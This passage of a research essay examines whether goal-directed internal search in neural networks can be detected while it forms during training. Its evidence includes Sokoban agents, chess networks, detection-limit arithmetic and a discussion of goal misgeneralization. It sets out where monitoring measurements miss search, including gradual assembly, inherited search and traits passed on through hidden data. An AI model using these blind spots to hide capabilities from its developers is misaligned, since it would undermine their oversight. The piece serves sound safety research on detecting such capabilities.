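| Sokoban DRC (Bush and colleagues) | Probes and altered plans | Readable plans and benefit from thinking steps | Both rose early and together; plans improved slightly afterwards | Every 1 million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million |
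| Sokoban DRC (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | Probes and altered plans | Benefit from thinking steps | Mostly present by 70 million moves; flat or falling after 200 million | Interval not given; run of 2,000 million moves |
| The same Sokoban DRC (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | Mechanism traced in the weights | Winner-takes-all connections | Right signs by 19 million moves; strength grew to the end | Interval not given; run of 2,000 million moves |
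| Graph-search transformer (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*) | Reconstructed algorithm | Mechanism in trained networks | Unknown | None for the mechanism |
| Leela Chess Zero (Jenner and colleagues) | Look-ahead that influences moves | Finished network | Unknown | None |
| Qwen-3 models (Hanna and Ameisen) | Representations of a planned word | Models of different sizes | Increased with size; unknown over training | None |
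| Gemma-2-2B (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*) | Representations of planned text | Versions before and after instruction tuning | Planning present in both | Two versions |

All three training curves in the table come from one architecture playing one game, and two come from the same trained network, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. All three show that planning formed early and continued to change afterwards, but none establishes or rules out that it formed through a transition.

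The DRC design probably makes search unusually easy to learn. The network applies the same small set of weights to every square, several times before each move. Once training has found weights that extend a path by one square, the network can use them anywhere on the board and at each repetition. A small improvement to these weights can therefore help in many positions, which favours early and fairly rapid formation of search. A transformer can't reuse its layers in this way, so its look-ahead could take longer to develop.

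Sokoban also suits this kind of search. Each push affects only nearby squares, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search. Because one bad push can make a level unsolvable, planning helps early in training. Language has far more possible continuations, and a model can lower its loss for a long time without planning.

Some of the networks needed for a broader comparison already exist. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in two differently shaped DRC agents, in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a ResNet, a network that passes its input once through a long series of layers. In the ResNet, which also plays Sokoban, the planned box routes became easier to read up to about the tenth of its 24 layers, as if each layer extended the plan a little. The researchers examined all of these agents only after training. Checkpoints from the ResNet's training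 would be especially useful because it learned the same game without reusing its weights from one layer to the next. If its planning developed much more slowly than the DRC agent's, the early rise in the DRC agent would be better evidence about that architecture than about search in general.

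## Choosing measurements that could show search forming

In the Sokoban networks, the success rate, the benefit from thinking steps and the winner-takes-all connections changed on different schedules, so whether search seemed to form suddenly depended on what the researchers measured. A careful observer would begin with the cheapest measurement and add others that come closer to the search itself. Each can fail in two directions:

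| Measurement | How it could miss a search | How it could suggest a false transition |
|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | Search matters in too few examples | Another ability, or a change in training settings, lowers the loss |
| Score on a targeted test | Another part of the network overrides the search | The scoring rule turns steady progress into a jump |
| Gain from extra computation | The network can't use extra time, or already takes enough | Extra time also improves heuristics |
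| Probes for plans | The plan has a form the probe can't read | The probe fits one checkpoint but not earlier ones |
| Measure of a known circuit | The network searches with a different circuit | The network moves an existing search to new components |
| Local learning coefficient | Search replaces heuristics of similar complexity | Unrelated structures form |

### The overall loss

A large transition appears as a brief bump in how fast the loss changes. Even induction heads left only a small bump in the loss of the language models where researchers first studied them. Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to find this way, so the absence of a bump isn't evidence that nothing changed.

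A bump isn't good evidence of search either, because learning other abilities or a scheduled change in the size of the training steps can also cause one.

### Scores on targeted tests

A targeted test consists of problems that should be solvable by search but not by heuristics. The test is more informative if the observer subtracts a score that reflects the same general skill but doesn't require search. Barez and colleagues describe a similar measure that Olsson and colleagues used to track how well language models use earlier text. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. General skill affects both losses, so the difference mainly reflects what the model gains from the extra text. The difference changed abruptly while induction heads were forming.

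For Sokoban, the observer could compare the loss on the first push between levels where the obvious push is correct and levels where it blocks a corridor the player will need later. Learning to make obvious pushes would widen the gap between the two losses, and learning to look ahead would narrow it. A heuristic against blocking corridors would also narrow it, so the test should include several kinds of trap, including some that never occur in training.

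The scoring rule can also create a jump by itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because researchers chose a nonlinear or discontinuous metric. The same can happen across the checkpoints of one model. Suppose that a puzzle takes 20 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. A network with accuracy p on single steps then solves a share p²⁰ of the puzzles:

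| Accuracy on single steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

The accuracy rises evenly, but about two-thirds of the gain in solved puzzles comes in the last third of the improvement.

Scoring single steps can have the opposite fault of making a sudden change look small. Suppose heuristics get 19 of the 20 steps right and always fail at the other one, which requires search. If search then forms suddenly, the share of solved puzzles jumps from 0 to 100%, while accuracy on single steps rises only from 95% to 100%. The observer can avoid both problems by recording the probability the network gives to the correct move at the step that requires search.

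Some jumps remain even under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score all began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Because this threshold is defined by loss rather than training time, the improvement could still have taken many steps if the loss was falling slowly at that stage.

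*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, and that a model's usefulness often depends on the nonlinear score. A developer who wants to know when a network can finish long tasks should therefore keep the whole-task score, although it can't show how fast the underlying search formed.

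### Gradual change behind a sudden score

Even a real jump in a well-chosen score can follow a long period of gradual change inside the network. Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed this with parity tasks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). In one task, the answer was the parity of 3 particular bits out of 50. There are 19,600 possible sets of 3, and a network that uses the wrong set does no better than chance, even if two of its bits are right. With most network designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

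None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, as a few would have if the networks had been trying sets of bits at random until they found the right one. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, in simplified networks, the gradient is slightly stronger for the relevant bits from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference. To make the progress visible, they tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value, which increased during the plateau. Two of their network designs had no plateau on the same kind of task, so the shape of the curve depended on the network as well as the problem.

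In 2023, Nanda and colleagues measured a specific mechanism behind grokking. Their network added numbers modulo 113 by converting them into rotations at five frequencies. They computed the loss in two altered versions of the network's output:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the components at the five frequencies. It falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** removes only those components and uses the training examples. It rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism instead of memory.

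The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The ordinary losses on training and new examples stayed flat during that period, and the sudden improvement on new examples came only afterwards. However, another internal measurement, the concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies, changed sharply rather than smoothly.

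Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in tasks with known intermediate steps in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic problems, including adding and multiplying binary numbers, visiting the points of a graph in breadth-first order (nearest first), choosing activities from a timetable, and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. On six problems, the loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped abruptly. The loss also dropped abruptly within individual training runs.

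Before the drop, probes could already read intermediate results from the networks, such as the digit carried in addition. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. To check whether the networks used them, they erased each feature and compared the damage with that from erasing a random direction in the network's activity:

| Task and input size | Erased feature | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
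|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carried digit | 41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carried digit | 50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carried digit | 75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next digit of the first number | 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next digit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next digit of the first number | 6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carried digit | 20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next digit of the first number | 0.05 |
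| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number was negative | 4.1 |
| Breadth-first order, 11 points | Points waiting for a visit | 43.6 |

Once the networks could do the task, they relied on most of these features, some of them heavily, though the results for the next digit were erratic. The test doesn't show that the features already played the same role on the plateau. Many of the features also became harder to read after the drop, perhaps because the networks had switched to other representations.

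These results are consistent with the claim that gradient descent strengthens only what already helps. The quiet features grew while the loss hardly moved, but gradient descent responds to any slope, even one too small to see on a graph. The parts of a search could grow in the same way, and someone tracking only the loss would then date their formation too late.

Internal change can also be abrupt. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, BERT's attention to grammatical relations increased suddenly, and its score on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the attention patterns throughout training, the test score did not jump. Both jumps remained when they used continuous scores. Only measurements inside the network can therefore show whether the mechanism behind a sudden jump in score formed gradually or suddenly.

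### Gain from extra computation

A network that searches should often choose better if it has time to examine more candidates. The observer can test for this by giving each checkpoint extra computation steps before it acts, as in the Sokoban studies. The test requires a network that can keep computing before it answers, and the gain may shrink once the network has learned to take the time it needs.

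An observer can read out the answer a transformer would give after only some of its layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used this method on the 15-layer network of Leela Chess Zero and had the versions with fewer layers play one another. The chess rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,082 after 11 and 2,268 after all 15.

The early layers seemed to choose moves using increasingly complex heuristics. In one puzzle, early layers favoured greedy captures, later layers favoured checks, and the full network found the winning sacrifice. More computation can improve play through better heuristics, so such an improvement doesn't establish search.

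### Look-ahead that the final move does not reflect

Reading the layers separately also revealed puzzles that the chess network solved at an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the full network strongly favoured each of the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played.

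Look-ahead worked much as it did on the solved puzzles. A probe identified the player's move after the current one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. Blocking a single connection that carried information about this later move made the winning move less likely in many positions.

The final layers appear to override the solution because they favour safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of a forcing one. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than remove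 an override.

The researchers ran the search program that supplies the network's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective was not the cause. The network had probably never been trained on these positions and applied a preference that usually works well.

An override like this could distort a training record. Look-ahead might improve for a long time while the score on sacrifices stayed low. If the preference for safety then weakened, the score could jump even though look-ahead had not changed. Researchers can check for this by reading answers from the middle layers of each checkpoint.

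### Probes for plans

Probes can detect a plan that never reaches the output, but only if the plan has the form the observer expects. The Sokoban probes tested for information about individual squares, so they might have missed a plan stored as a list of subgoals, such as clearing a corridor before filling a target.

A successful probe needs two further checks. The first is to probe an untrained network as a baseline, because a probe can sometimes extract an answer from input that the network has passed along. The second is to alter the supposed plan and see whether the network's behaviour changes, since a network may carry information that it doesn't use.

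Probes can also create a false transition. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the direction representing a feature can keep drifting after the feature's meaning has settled. A probe trained on the last checkpoint may therefore fail on earlier checkpoints that represent the same plan along a different direction, and the plan will seem to form later than it did. Training a new probe for each checkpoint avoids this problem.

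### Measures of a known circuit

A progress measure can be more precise than a probe, but researchers usually have to know the mechanism first. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss only after they had analysed a finished network and found the five frequencies it used. They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. Measuring the winner-takes-all connections in the Sokoban network also required knowing how the trained network selects a route.

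A measure based on the finished network's circuit can miss earlier search because, as Barez and colleagues note, an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change. If an early search used other components, the measure would stay near zero and then rise when the network switched, although search had been present all along. A ratio such as the one in the Sokoban study can also jump while the connections themselves are still weak. The observer should therefore record the circuit's absolute strength and, at each checkpoint, how much performance falls without it.

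### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can measure the loss surface without knowing the model's mechanism. One such measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss approaches zero. A low value means the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, which is a sign of a simpler solution according to singular learning theory.

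For example, a network with one weight w and a loss of w² has a coefficient of 1/2. If the permitted rise in loss becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range of acceptable weights becomes 100 times smaller. With a loss of w⁴, the coefficient is 1/4 and the range becomes only 10 times smaller. In real networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by repeatedly disturbing the weights near a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises on average.

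Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in two small transformers and divided training into stages at the points where it briefly levelled off. The language model, which had about 3 million weights, went through five stages. It first learned which words follow which, then common longer phrases, and then the two components of its induction heads, one after the other. The researchers used other measurements to match these abilities to the stages, because the coefficient alone would not have identified any of them. They expect such changes to be more gradual in larger models.

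Researchers still disagree about how the theory connects to ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that gradient descent is closer than it appears to the ideal statistical learner that the theory describes exactly. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer the solutions that the theory favours, although it finds that one idealized form of noisy descent does tend toward them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the coefficient to reinforcement learning and calls the link to stages in ordinary training conjectural. An observer can still use a change in the coefficient to decide where to look, but the theory does not guarantee that a smooth curve means no search formed.

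### How often to save checkpoints

All the internal measurements depend on the spacing of the checkpoints. Suppose a search forms between steps 25 million and 34 million, and the developer saved checkpoints every 20 million steps. The change falls wholly between the checkpoints at 20 and 40 million. Comparing those two checkpoints can show that something changed, but not whether the change took a single step or the full 20 million. If a change lasting 9 million steps began at a random time, it would have a 55% chance of falling wholly between two checkpoints. Otherwise, one checkpoint would fall partway through the change, which still wouldn't be enough to show how it progressed.

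Filling in the missing values doesn't solve this. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* locates sharp bends in a curve with a formula that estimates values where no checkpoint exists. In the example, a straight line between the two checkpoints would place the start of the change 5 million steps too early and make the change look less than half as fast as it was.

To guarantee five checkpoints within those 9 million steps, the developer would have to save one every 1.8 million steps. Over a run of 2 billion steps, that comes to about 1,100 checkpoints instead of 100. Running the targeted tests frequently during training and keeping only the scores would take less storage, but then the observer must choose the tests in advance.

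The developer could also restart from the checkpoint at 20 million and save more often. This requires having kept the order of the training data, the random seeds and the optimizer's internal state. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers restarted training with different random noise. Runs restarted early in training could end in different kinds of solution, while runs restarted later tended to end in closely related ones. Replaying an early stage without restoring the original conditions might therefore produce a different transition, or none.

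### When the form of the search is unknown

If nobody knows how a network might search, the observer can start with the finished network. Altering candidate plans and tracing the effects may reveal a mechanism, which the observer can then look for in earlier checkpoints. The observer should also examine a few intermediate checkpoints in the same way, because a search could have formed and faded before training ended.

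Some methods can detect a change without a description of the mechanism behind it. Kangaslahti and colleagues found hidden breakthroughs by grouping individual examples by how their loss changed. Another method fits a statistical model to many measurements at once and divides the run into phases. Barez and colleagues also describe a version of the local learning coefficient for individual attention heads. In a two-layer transformer, it helped researchers find a previously unknown circuit that memorizes common combinations of words, but it requires a lot of computation and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. These methods can show where something changed, but the observer must still find out whether the change involved search.

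A behavioural test can get closer to that question by changing something that matters only through its later consequences. In Sokoban, the observer could add a wall near the far end of a route and see whether the network changes its first move. A rule that uses only nearby squares would not respond. Repeating this at every checkpoint with many kinds of obstacle would give a rough measure of how far ahead consequences affect the network's moves, however it represents its plans. A heuristic that uses the whole board could still pass without searching.

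The observer could also give a copy of each checkpoint a little extra training on problems that require search, and count how many examples it needs before it passes the targeted test. Barez and colleagues report that extra training on a task makes abilities appear in less capable models, and that measuring this effect in small models let researchers predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. If later checkpoints needed steadily fewer examples, the parts of a search might be accumulating even though the ordinary test score was flat. But the extra training could also build the search by itself, so an untrained network should receive the same examples for comparison.

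## Working out what a smooth training record rules out

A smooth training record can rule out some of the ways in which search might have formed. To find out which ones, the developer can work through four steps:

1. Describe the search that would matter: which problems it would work on, how far ahead it would look, and by what standard it would choose.
2. Estimate the change it would cause in each measurement, meaning how many predictions it would improve and by how much.
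3. Calculate each measurement's detection limit, the smallest change it could tell apart from noise and ordinary improvement, and set aside any measurement whose limit is larger than the expected change.
4. List the routes by which the search could have formed without causing such a change, and check which of them were open in this run.

The description in step 1 has to name the kind of problem, because a network may plan on some tasks and not on others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested Gemma-2-2B on a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes by choosing possible rhymes in advance. Gemma seemed to choose its rhyme only when it reached the last word. But Gemma sometimes planned on programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, it represented the "1" that selects that element several tokens before writing it, and the code failed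 when the researchers suppressed this representation. A developer who had tracked only rhymes would have no evidence about planning in code.

A smooth record is much stronger evidence against search if the score on a targeted test stayed flat, at a level heuristics can achieve, than if it rose steadily. Even a search that formed gradually should have raised the score above that level. A steady rise means that something improved without a transition, and it might have been search.

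### The smallest change a measurement can detect

Suppose goal-directed internal search improves one prediction in 10,000 by 0.5 nats, the unit of loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. For that prediction, the model gives the correct answer about 1.65 times its former probability. The average loss falls by 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.00005 nats.

Losses on individual predictions vary far more than that. If their standard deviation, or spread, is 2.5 nats, the average over n independent predictions has a standard error of 2.5/√n. To require that the change be at least three standard errors, the developer needs

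n = (3 × spread / change)²

| Measurement | Expected change (nats) | Spread (nats) | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss against a known baseline | 0.00005 | 2.5 | 22.5 billion |
| Same predictions at two checkpoints | 0.00005 | 0.3 | 324 million |
| Only the predictions that search improves | 0.5 | 2.5 | 225 |

Comparing the same predictions at two checkpoints cancels most of the variation, because a prediction that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. In the example, they can detect differences about eight times smaller.

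The same formula gives the detection limit of an existing test set. *Rho-1* (2024), a study of how the loss on individual tokens changes during training, used about 320,000 validation tokens. With that many, the smallest detectable change in average loss is about 0.013 nats against a known baseline and 0.0016 nats in a paired comparison. The assumed search would change the average loss by about a thirtieth of the smaller figure.

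The last row of the table assumes that search improves performance on every problem in the targeted test. If it improves performance on only 10% of them, the average change is a tenth as large and the developer needs 22,500 problems. At 1%, the developer needs 2.25 million.

### Assumptions that make the limits look better

The first row treats the earlier loss as known exactly. If the developer must estimate it from a separate sample, both estimates have errors, so each sample must contain 45 billion predictions.

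All three rows assume independent predictions, but predictions from one document tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading-comprehension test that asks several questions about each passage. A factor that size would multiply every number in the table by about nine, so the targeted test would need about 2,100 problems. Rotated copies of one Sokoban level would also violate the independence assumption.

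A change exactly at the detection limit passes the three-standard-error threshold only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. The developer needs about 370 affected problems, instead of 225, to detect the search 80% of the time, and about 540 to detect it 95% of the time. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. In 1,000 comparisons between checkpoints, chance alone would produce one or two apparent improvements of three standard errors. A threshold of 4.5 standard errors would make these false alarms rare, but it requires 2.25 times as many predictions.

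The paired spread of 0.3 nats may also be too low. *Rho-1* saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens of further training and found that the loss on many tokens kept fluctuating, and that 12% of tokens ended with a higher loss. If the paired spread were 1 nat, the figure in the second row would rise from 324 million to 3.6 billion.

Adding test problems doesn't remove the noise from random changes in the weights, which can temporarily shift a checkpoint's score slightly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this movement between checkpoints correlates strongly with the variation between runs that use different random seeds or data orders. A developer can therefore get some idea of all three kinds of variation from one run, and five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate on almost all the benchmarks. If random changes in the weights moved the average loss by 0.001, the noise would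 be twenty times the contribution of the search, however many predictions the developer scored.

### Ordinary improvement

The network also keeps learning other things while the developer looks for search. Suppose that between two checkpoints, ordinary learning lowers the average loss by 0.01 and search lowers it by a further 0.00005. To recognise the contribution from search, the developer would have to predict the ordinary fall to within about one part in 600. With a larger sample, the developer could measure the total fall more precisely but still couldn't separate its causes.

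Averaging the training loss over a longer stretch makes this worse. The model in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* was trained on 300 billion tokens. Collecting 22.5 billion predictions from the training loss would take 7.5% of such a run, and ordinary learning would continue during that time.

A second run could help estimate ordinary improvement, since the same study found that the loss on a given token tends to fall at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. But search might also form at a similar time in both runs, and subtracting one loss curve from the other would then remove its effect. To avoid this, the second run would need training data that gives search no advantage, but changing the data could also alter ordinary learning.

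Predictions that get worse can hide part of the improvement in the average. Kangaslahti and colleagues split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving, and found pairs of groups whose losses moved in opposite directions. In one pair, the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", while it rose on similar-looking phrases such as list items. If a new search made half as many predictions worse as it made better, by the same amount, its net effect on the average would halve, and the developer would need four times as many predictions to detect it.

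These difficulties matter much less for the targeted test. Ordinary learning might also reduce the loss on the test's problems by 0.01 nats, but the search reduces it by 0.5 nats.

### How far a smooth record lowers the probability

If search forms gradually, even a very sensitive measurement won't detect a transition. For example, say search forms in 200 of 1,000 training runs, and forms suddenly in 100 of those. If the measurements detect 80 of the sudden cases and give no false alarms, the other 920 runs will have smooth records, and 120 of them will have formed a search. A smooth record therefore lowers the probability of search from 20% to about 13%.

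In general, if p is the starting probability, s the share of searches that form suddenly and c the share of sudden ones that the measurements catch, the probability after a smooth record is

p(1 − sc) / (1 − psc)

With p at 20%, the results are:

| Searches that form suddenly | 80% caught | 95% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| 95% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
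| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

If half of searches form suddenly, perfect detection lowers the probability that a network with a smooth record searches only from 13% to 11%, because 100 of the 900 smooth records come from networks whose search formed gradually. Under the same assumption, increasing the number of targeted problems from 370 to 540 raises the catch rate from 80% to 95% but lowers the probability by only about one percentage point. The probability falls to about 2% only if 95% of searches form suddenly and the measurements catch 95% of those. The conclusion therefore depends far more on the premise that search must form suddenly than on the quality of the measurements. There are too few training curves from networks known to search to estimate reliably what share of searches form suddenly.

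Several smooth measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem. A developer who treated three of them as independent would lower the probability that the model has learned search from 20% to about 5%. But all three would miss the searches that formed gradually. Even if each independently caught 80% of those that formed suddenly, the correct figure would be 11%.

False alarms weaken the evidence slightly. If 10% of runs without search show a transition for some other reason, fewer smooth records come from runs without search, and the 13% rises to 14%.

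The result also depends on the starting probability of search, which has to come from somewhere other than the record. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al.) argues that a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors, and that training which never rewards a prediction for its effects has no direct reason to produce them. The argument is about harm rather than search itself, and it depends on assumptions about training. If a similar argument justified a starting probability of 5%, and if half of searches formed suddenly and 80% of those were detected, a smooth record would lower the probability to about 3%. Most of the reason for that low figure would be the argument about training, not the record.

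### Search inherited from earlier training

The calculation covers only search that formed during the recorded run. Developers often start with an already trained network, which may already search. Gemma-2-2B is a small example, since it already planned before instruction tuning.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, examined inheritance on a larger scale. They took nine models that reason in writing before answering and compared each with the base model it was made from. In each reasoning model, they identified between 5 and 15 recurring kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that produced it when added to the base model. They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to add each pattern.

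For four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model. For four models trained to copy another model's written reasoning, they closed only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught models when to use mechanisms they already had, while copying gave the other four models new ones. All four reinforcement-learning models belong to one family, and the mechanisms work through written text, so this isn't evidence of inherited internal search. But a network could inherit an internal search in the same way, and the record of its later training would not show the search forming.

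Suppose there is also an independent 10% chance that the starting network already searched. Combined with the 20% chance that search formed during the run, the chance that at least one of these is true is 28%. The smooth record from the first example lowers this only to about 22%. The developer can check for inherited search by running the targeted tests on the starting network.

### Search formed before the first checkpoint

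Even when training starts from random weights, the first checkpoint can come too late to show how planning formed. Suppose the Sokoban network's 2-billion-move training run had produced 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The first would have come at 100 million moves, but the network had most of the benefit from thinking steps by 70 million. The checkpoints would have shown only slow improvement in a network that could already plan.

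Saving checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million moves, and so on, doubling until the end of training, would avoid most of this problem with only 12 checkpoints. They would show that planning formed early, but the developer would need more of them to see how quickly it formed.

### Search copied from a system that searches

Leela Chess Zero's network learned from a search program that explores possible continuations and counts how often it visits each move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that training rewards the network for giving each move a probability that matches its share of the visits. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this as fitting a network to a stronger but slower teacher.

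One chess-playing network developed some look-ahead of its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

Training the network to copy visit counts could make it easier for look-ahead to form gradually. The counts give the network a detailed target in every position, so a slight improvement in look-ahead can lower the loss immediately, even if the network still gives the wrong move the highest probability. A smooth record from the copying stage would therefore be weak evidence that look-ahead had not formed.

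Checking the copied material for visible planning wouldn't be conclusive. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences. A bias is much simpler than a search, but the result shows that harmless-looking outputs can pass on a trait.

### Gradual assembly

Search can also develop gradually from heuristics or from parts that are useful on their own. Suppose a Sokoban network's look-ahead deepens in 20 small stages, each of which improves a targeted test by 0.025 nats. With 225 problems, the standard error is about 0.17 nats, which is too large to detect any single stage. The developer would need 90,000 problems to do so.

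The total improvement is 0.5 nats, which is large enough to detect with the original 225 problems. The developer should therefore compare the first checkpoint with the last, as well as looking for jumps between neighbouring ones. A large total improvement would show that a substantial change had occurred despite the smooth curve, but it would not prove that search had formed, because better heuristics might explain it.

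### A new goal for an existing search

A small change in the weights might redirect an existing search to a different goal. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, certain weights start paths next to targets. If every target in the training levels lay on a dark floor tile, training could shift these weights from targets to dark tiles without changing any of the network's moves there, so the loss and the scores would stay the same. In a level with dark tiles away from the targets, the same search would push boxes to the wrong places.

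This example is hypothetical, but a modest change to the real network did alter its search considerably. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain its plans by 1.2, the largest zigzag level it could solve grew from 15 squares across to 25. The network could search further, but its goal didn't change.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch goal misgeneralization. Measuring the amount of search can't reveal it. At several checkpoints, the developer has to run tests in which the possible goals lead to different actions, such as levels with dark tiles away from the targets.

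On the dark tiles, both goals earn the same reward, so training neither favours nor prevents a change of goal, and the weights could drift gradually from one to the other. Carlsmith's objection that each step of a gradual change would have to bring more reward therefore doesn't apply there.

### What a smooth record can exclude

A smooth record is good evidence against a transition that was larger than the detection limit, affected the measured problems and happened between the first and last checkpoints. For example, a developer might test each checkpoint on 540 independent Sokoban levels that require looking ahead, and see no transition. If a search had suddenly improved the model's performance on those levels by 0.5 nats, the test would have detected it about 95% of the time.

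Even the average loss can rule out the sudden arrival of a search that the network uses often. If search improved one prediction in 100 by 0.5 nats, the average loss would fall by 0.005. A paired comparison with a spread of 0.3 could detect that fall with 32,400 predictions, one-tenth of the validation set in *Rho-1*. The fall would still have to be fast enough to stand out from ordinary improvement.

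If a known circuit's connections stayed near zero at every checkpoint and removing them never affected the network's play, the network didn't come to rely on that circuit, though it may have searched using other connections.

A targeted score that stays flat throughout training rules out more than one that rises smoothly. A flat score is evidence against any search that would have raised the score by more than the detection limit, even if that search formed gradually. If the starting network also scored no better than heuristics could, the flat score is evidence against search inherited from that network too. It does not rule out search that works only on other kinds of problem, or search that another part of the network overrides.

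### Checking the measurements on networks known to search

The developer should estimate the catch rate in the calculation by training comparison networks that are known to develop search, applying the same measurements at the same checkpoint spacing, and counting how often they detect it. If the measurements detect search in all of five comparison runs, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the catch rate is above about 55%. At the same confidence level, showing a rate above 80% takes 14 detections in a row, and showing one above 95% takes 59. If some of the searches form gradually, these runs also provide evidence about s.

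The Sokoban studies come closest to such a test. In the agent Bush and colleagues studied, the probes for plans and the benefit from thinking steps both detected planning as it developed, which supports using the two measurements on similar agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks, which suggests that the training setup produces planning reliably enough for repeated comparison runs. Those networks don't yet add to the count, because the researchers examined them only after training.

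A comparison also needs networks that don't search, to measure the false-alarm rate. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* suggests a convenient pair, a network that searched after training on specially designed graphs and a weaker one trained on ordinary random graphs. The weaker network may still have searched over short distances, so the developer would have to check it first.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) offers another candidate, a model that reasons through internal steps without writing them out. An observer can read its preferred answer after each step. In 32% of cases, the model held one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another that it kept. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Counting reversals at every checkpoint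 would be straightforward, but a reversal doesn't prove that the model predicted and compared outcomes, so researchers would first need to establish that it searches.

Researchers can also check whether a negative result is informative by testing the same method elsewhere in the finished network. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for advance planning of rhymes in small open models. Altering the models' activity at the line break before the second line did not change the rhyme in any of 8,640 generated lines. The same alterations did change it when applied as the model wrote the rhyming word, so the method could affect rhymes. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they write it, but acknowledges that the tools used to find the alterations might miss some forms of planning. It also notes that earlier researchers had found rhyme planning in a model 100 to 1,000 times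 larger.

Planting a search in a finished network by extra training would take less compute than waiting for one to form, but it might make the test too easy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied language models deliberately trained to behave in undesired or unnatural ways. The training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the researchers generated the data all strongly affected how easily interpretability methods could find the planted behaviour. Behaviours mixed into more realistic training, or copied from another model, were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

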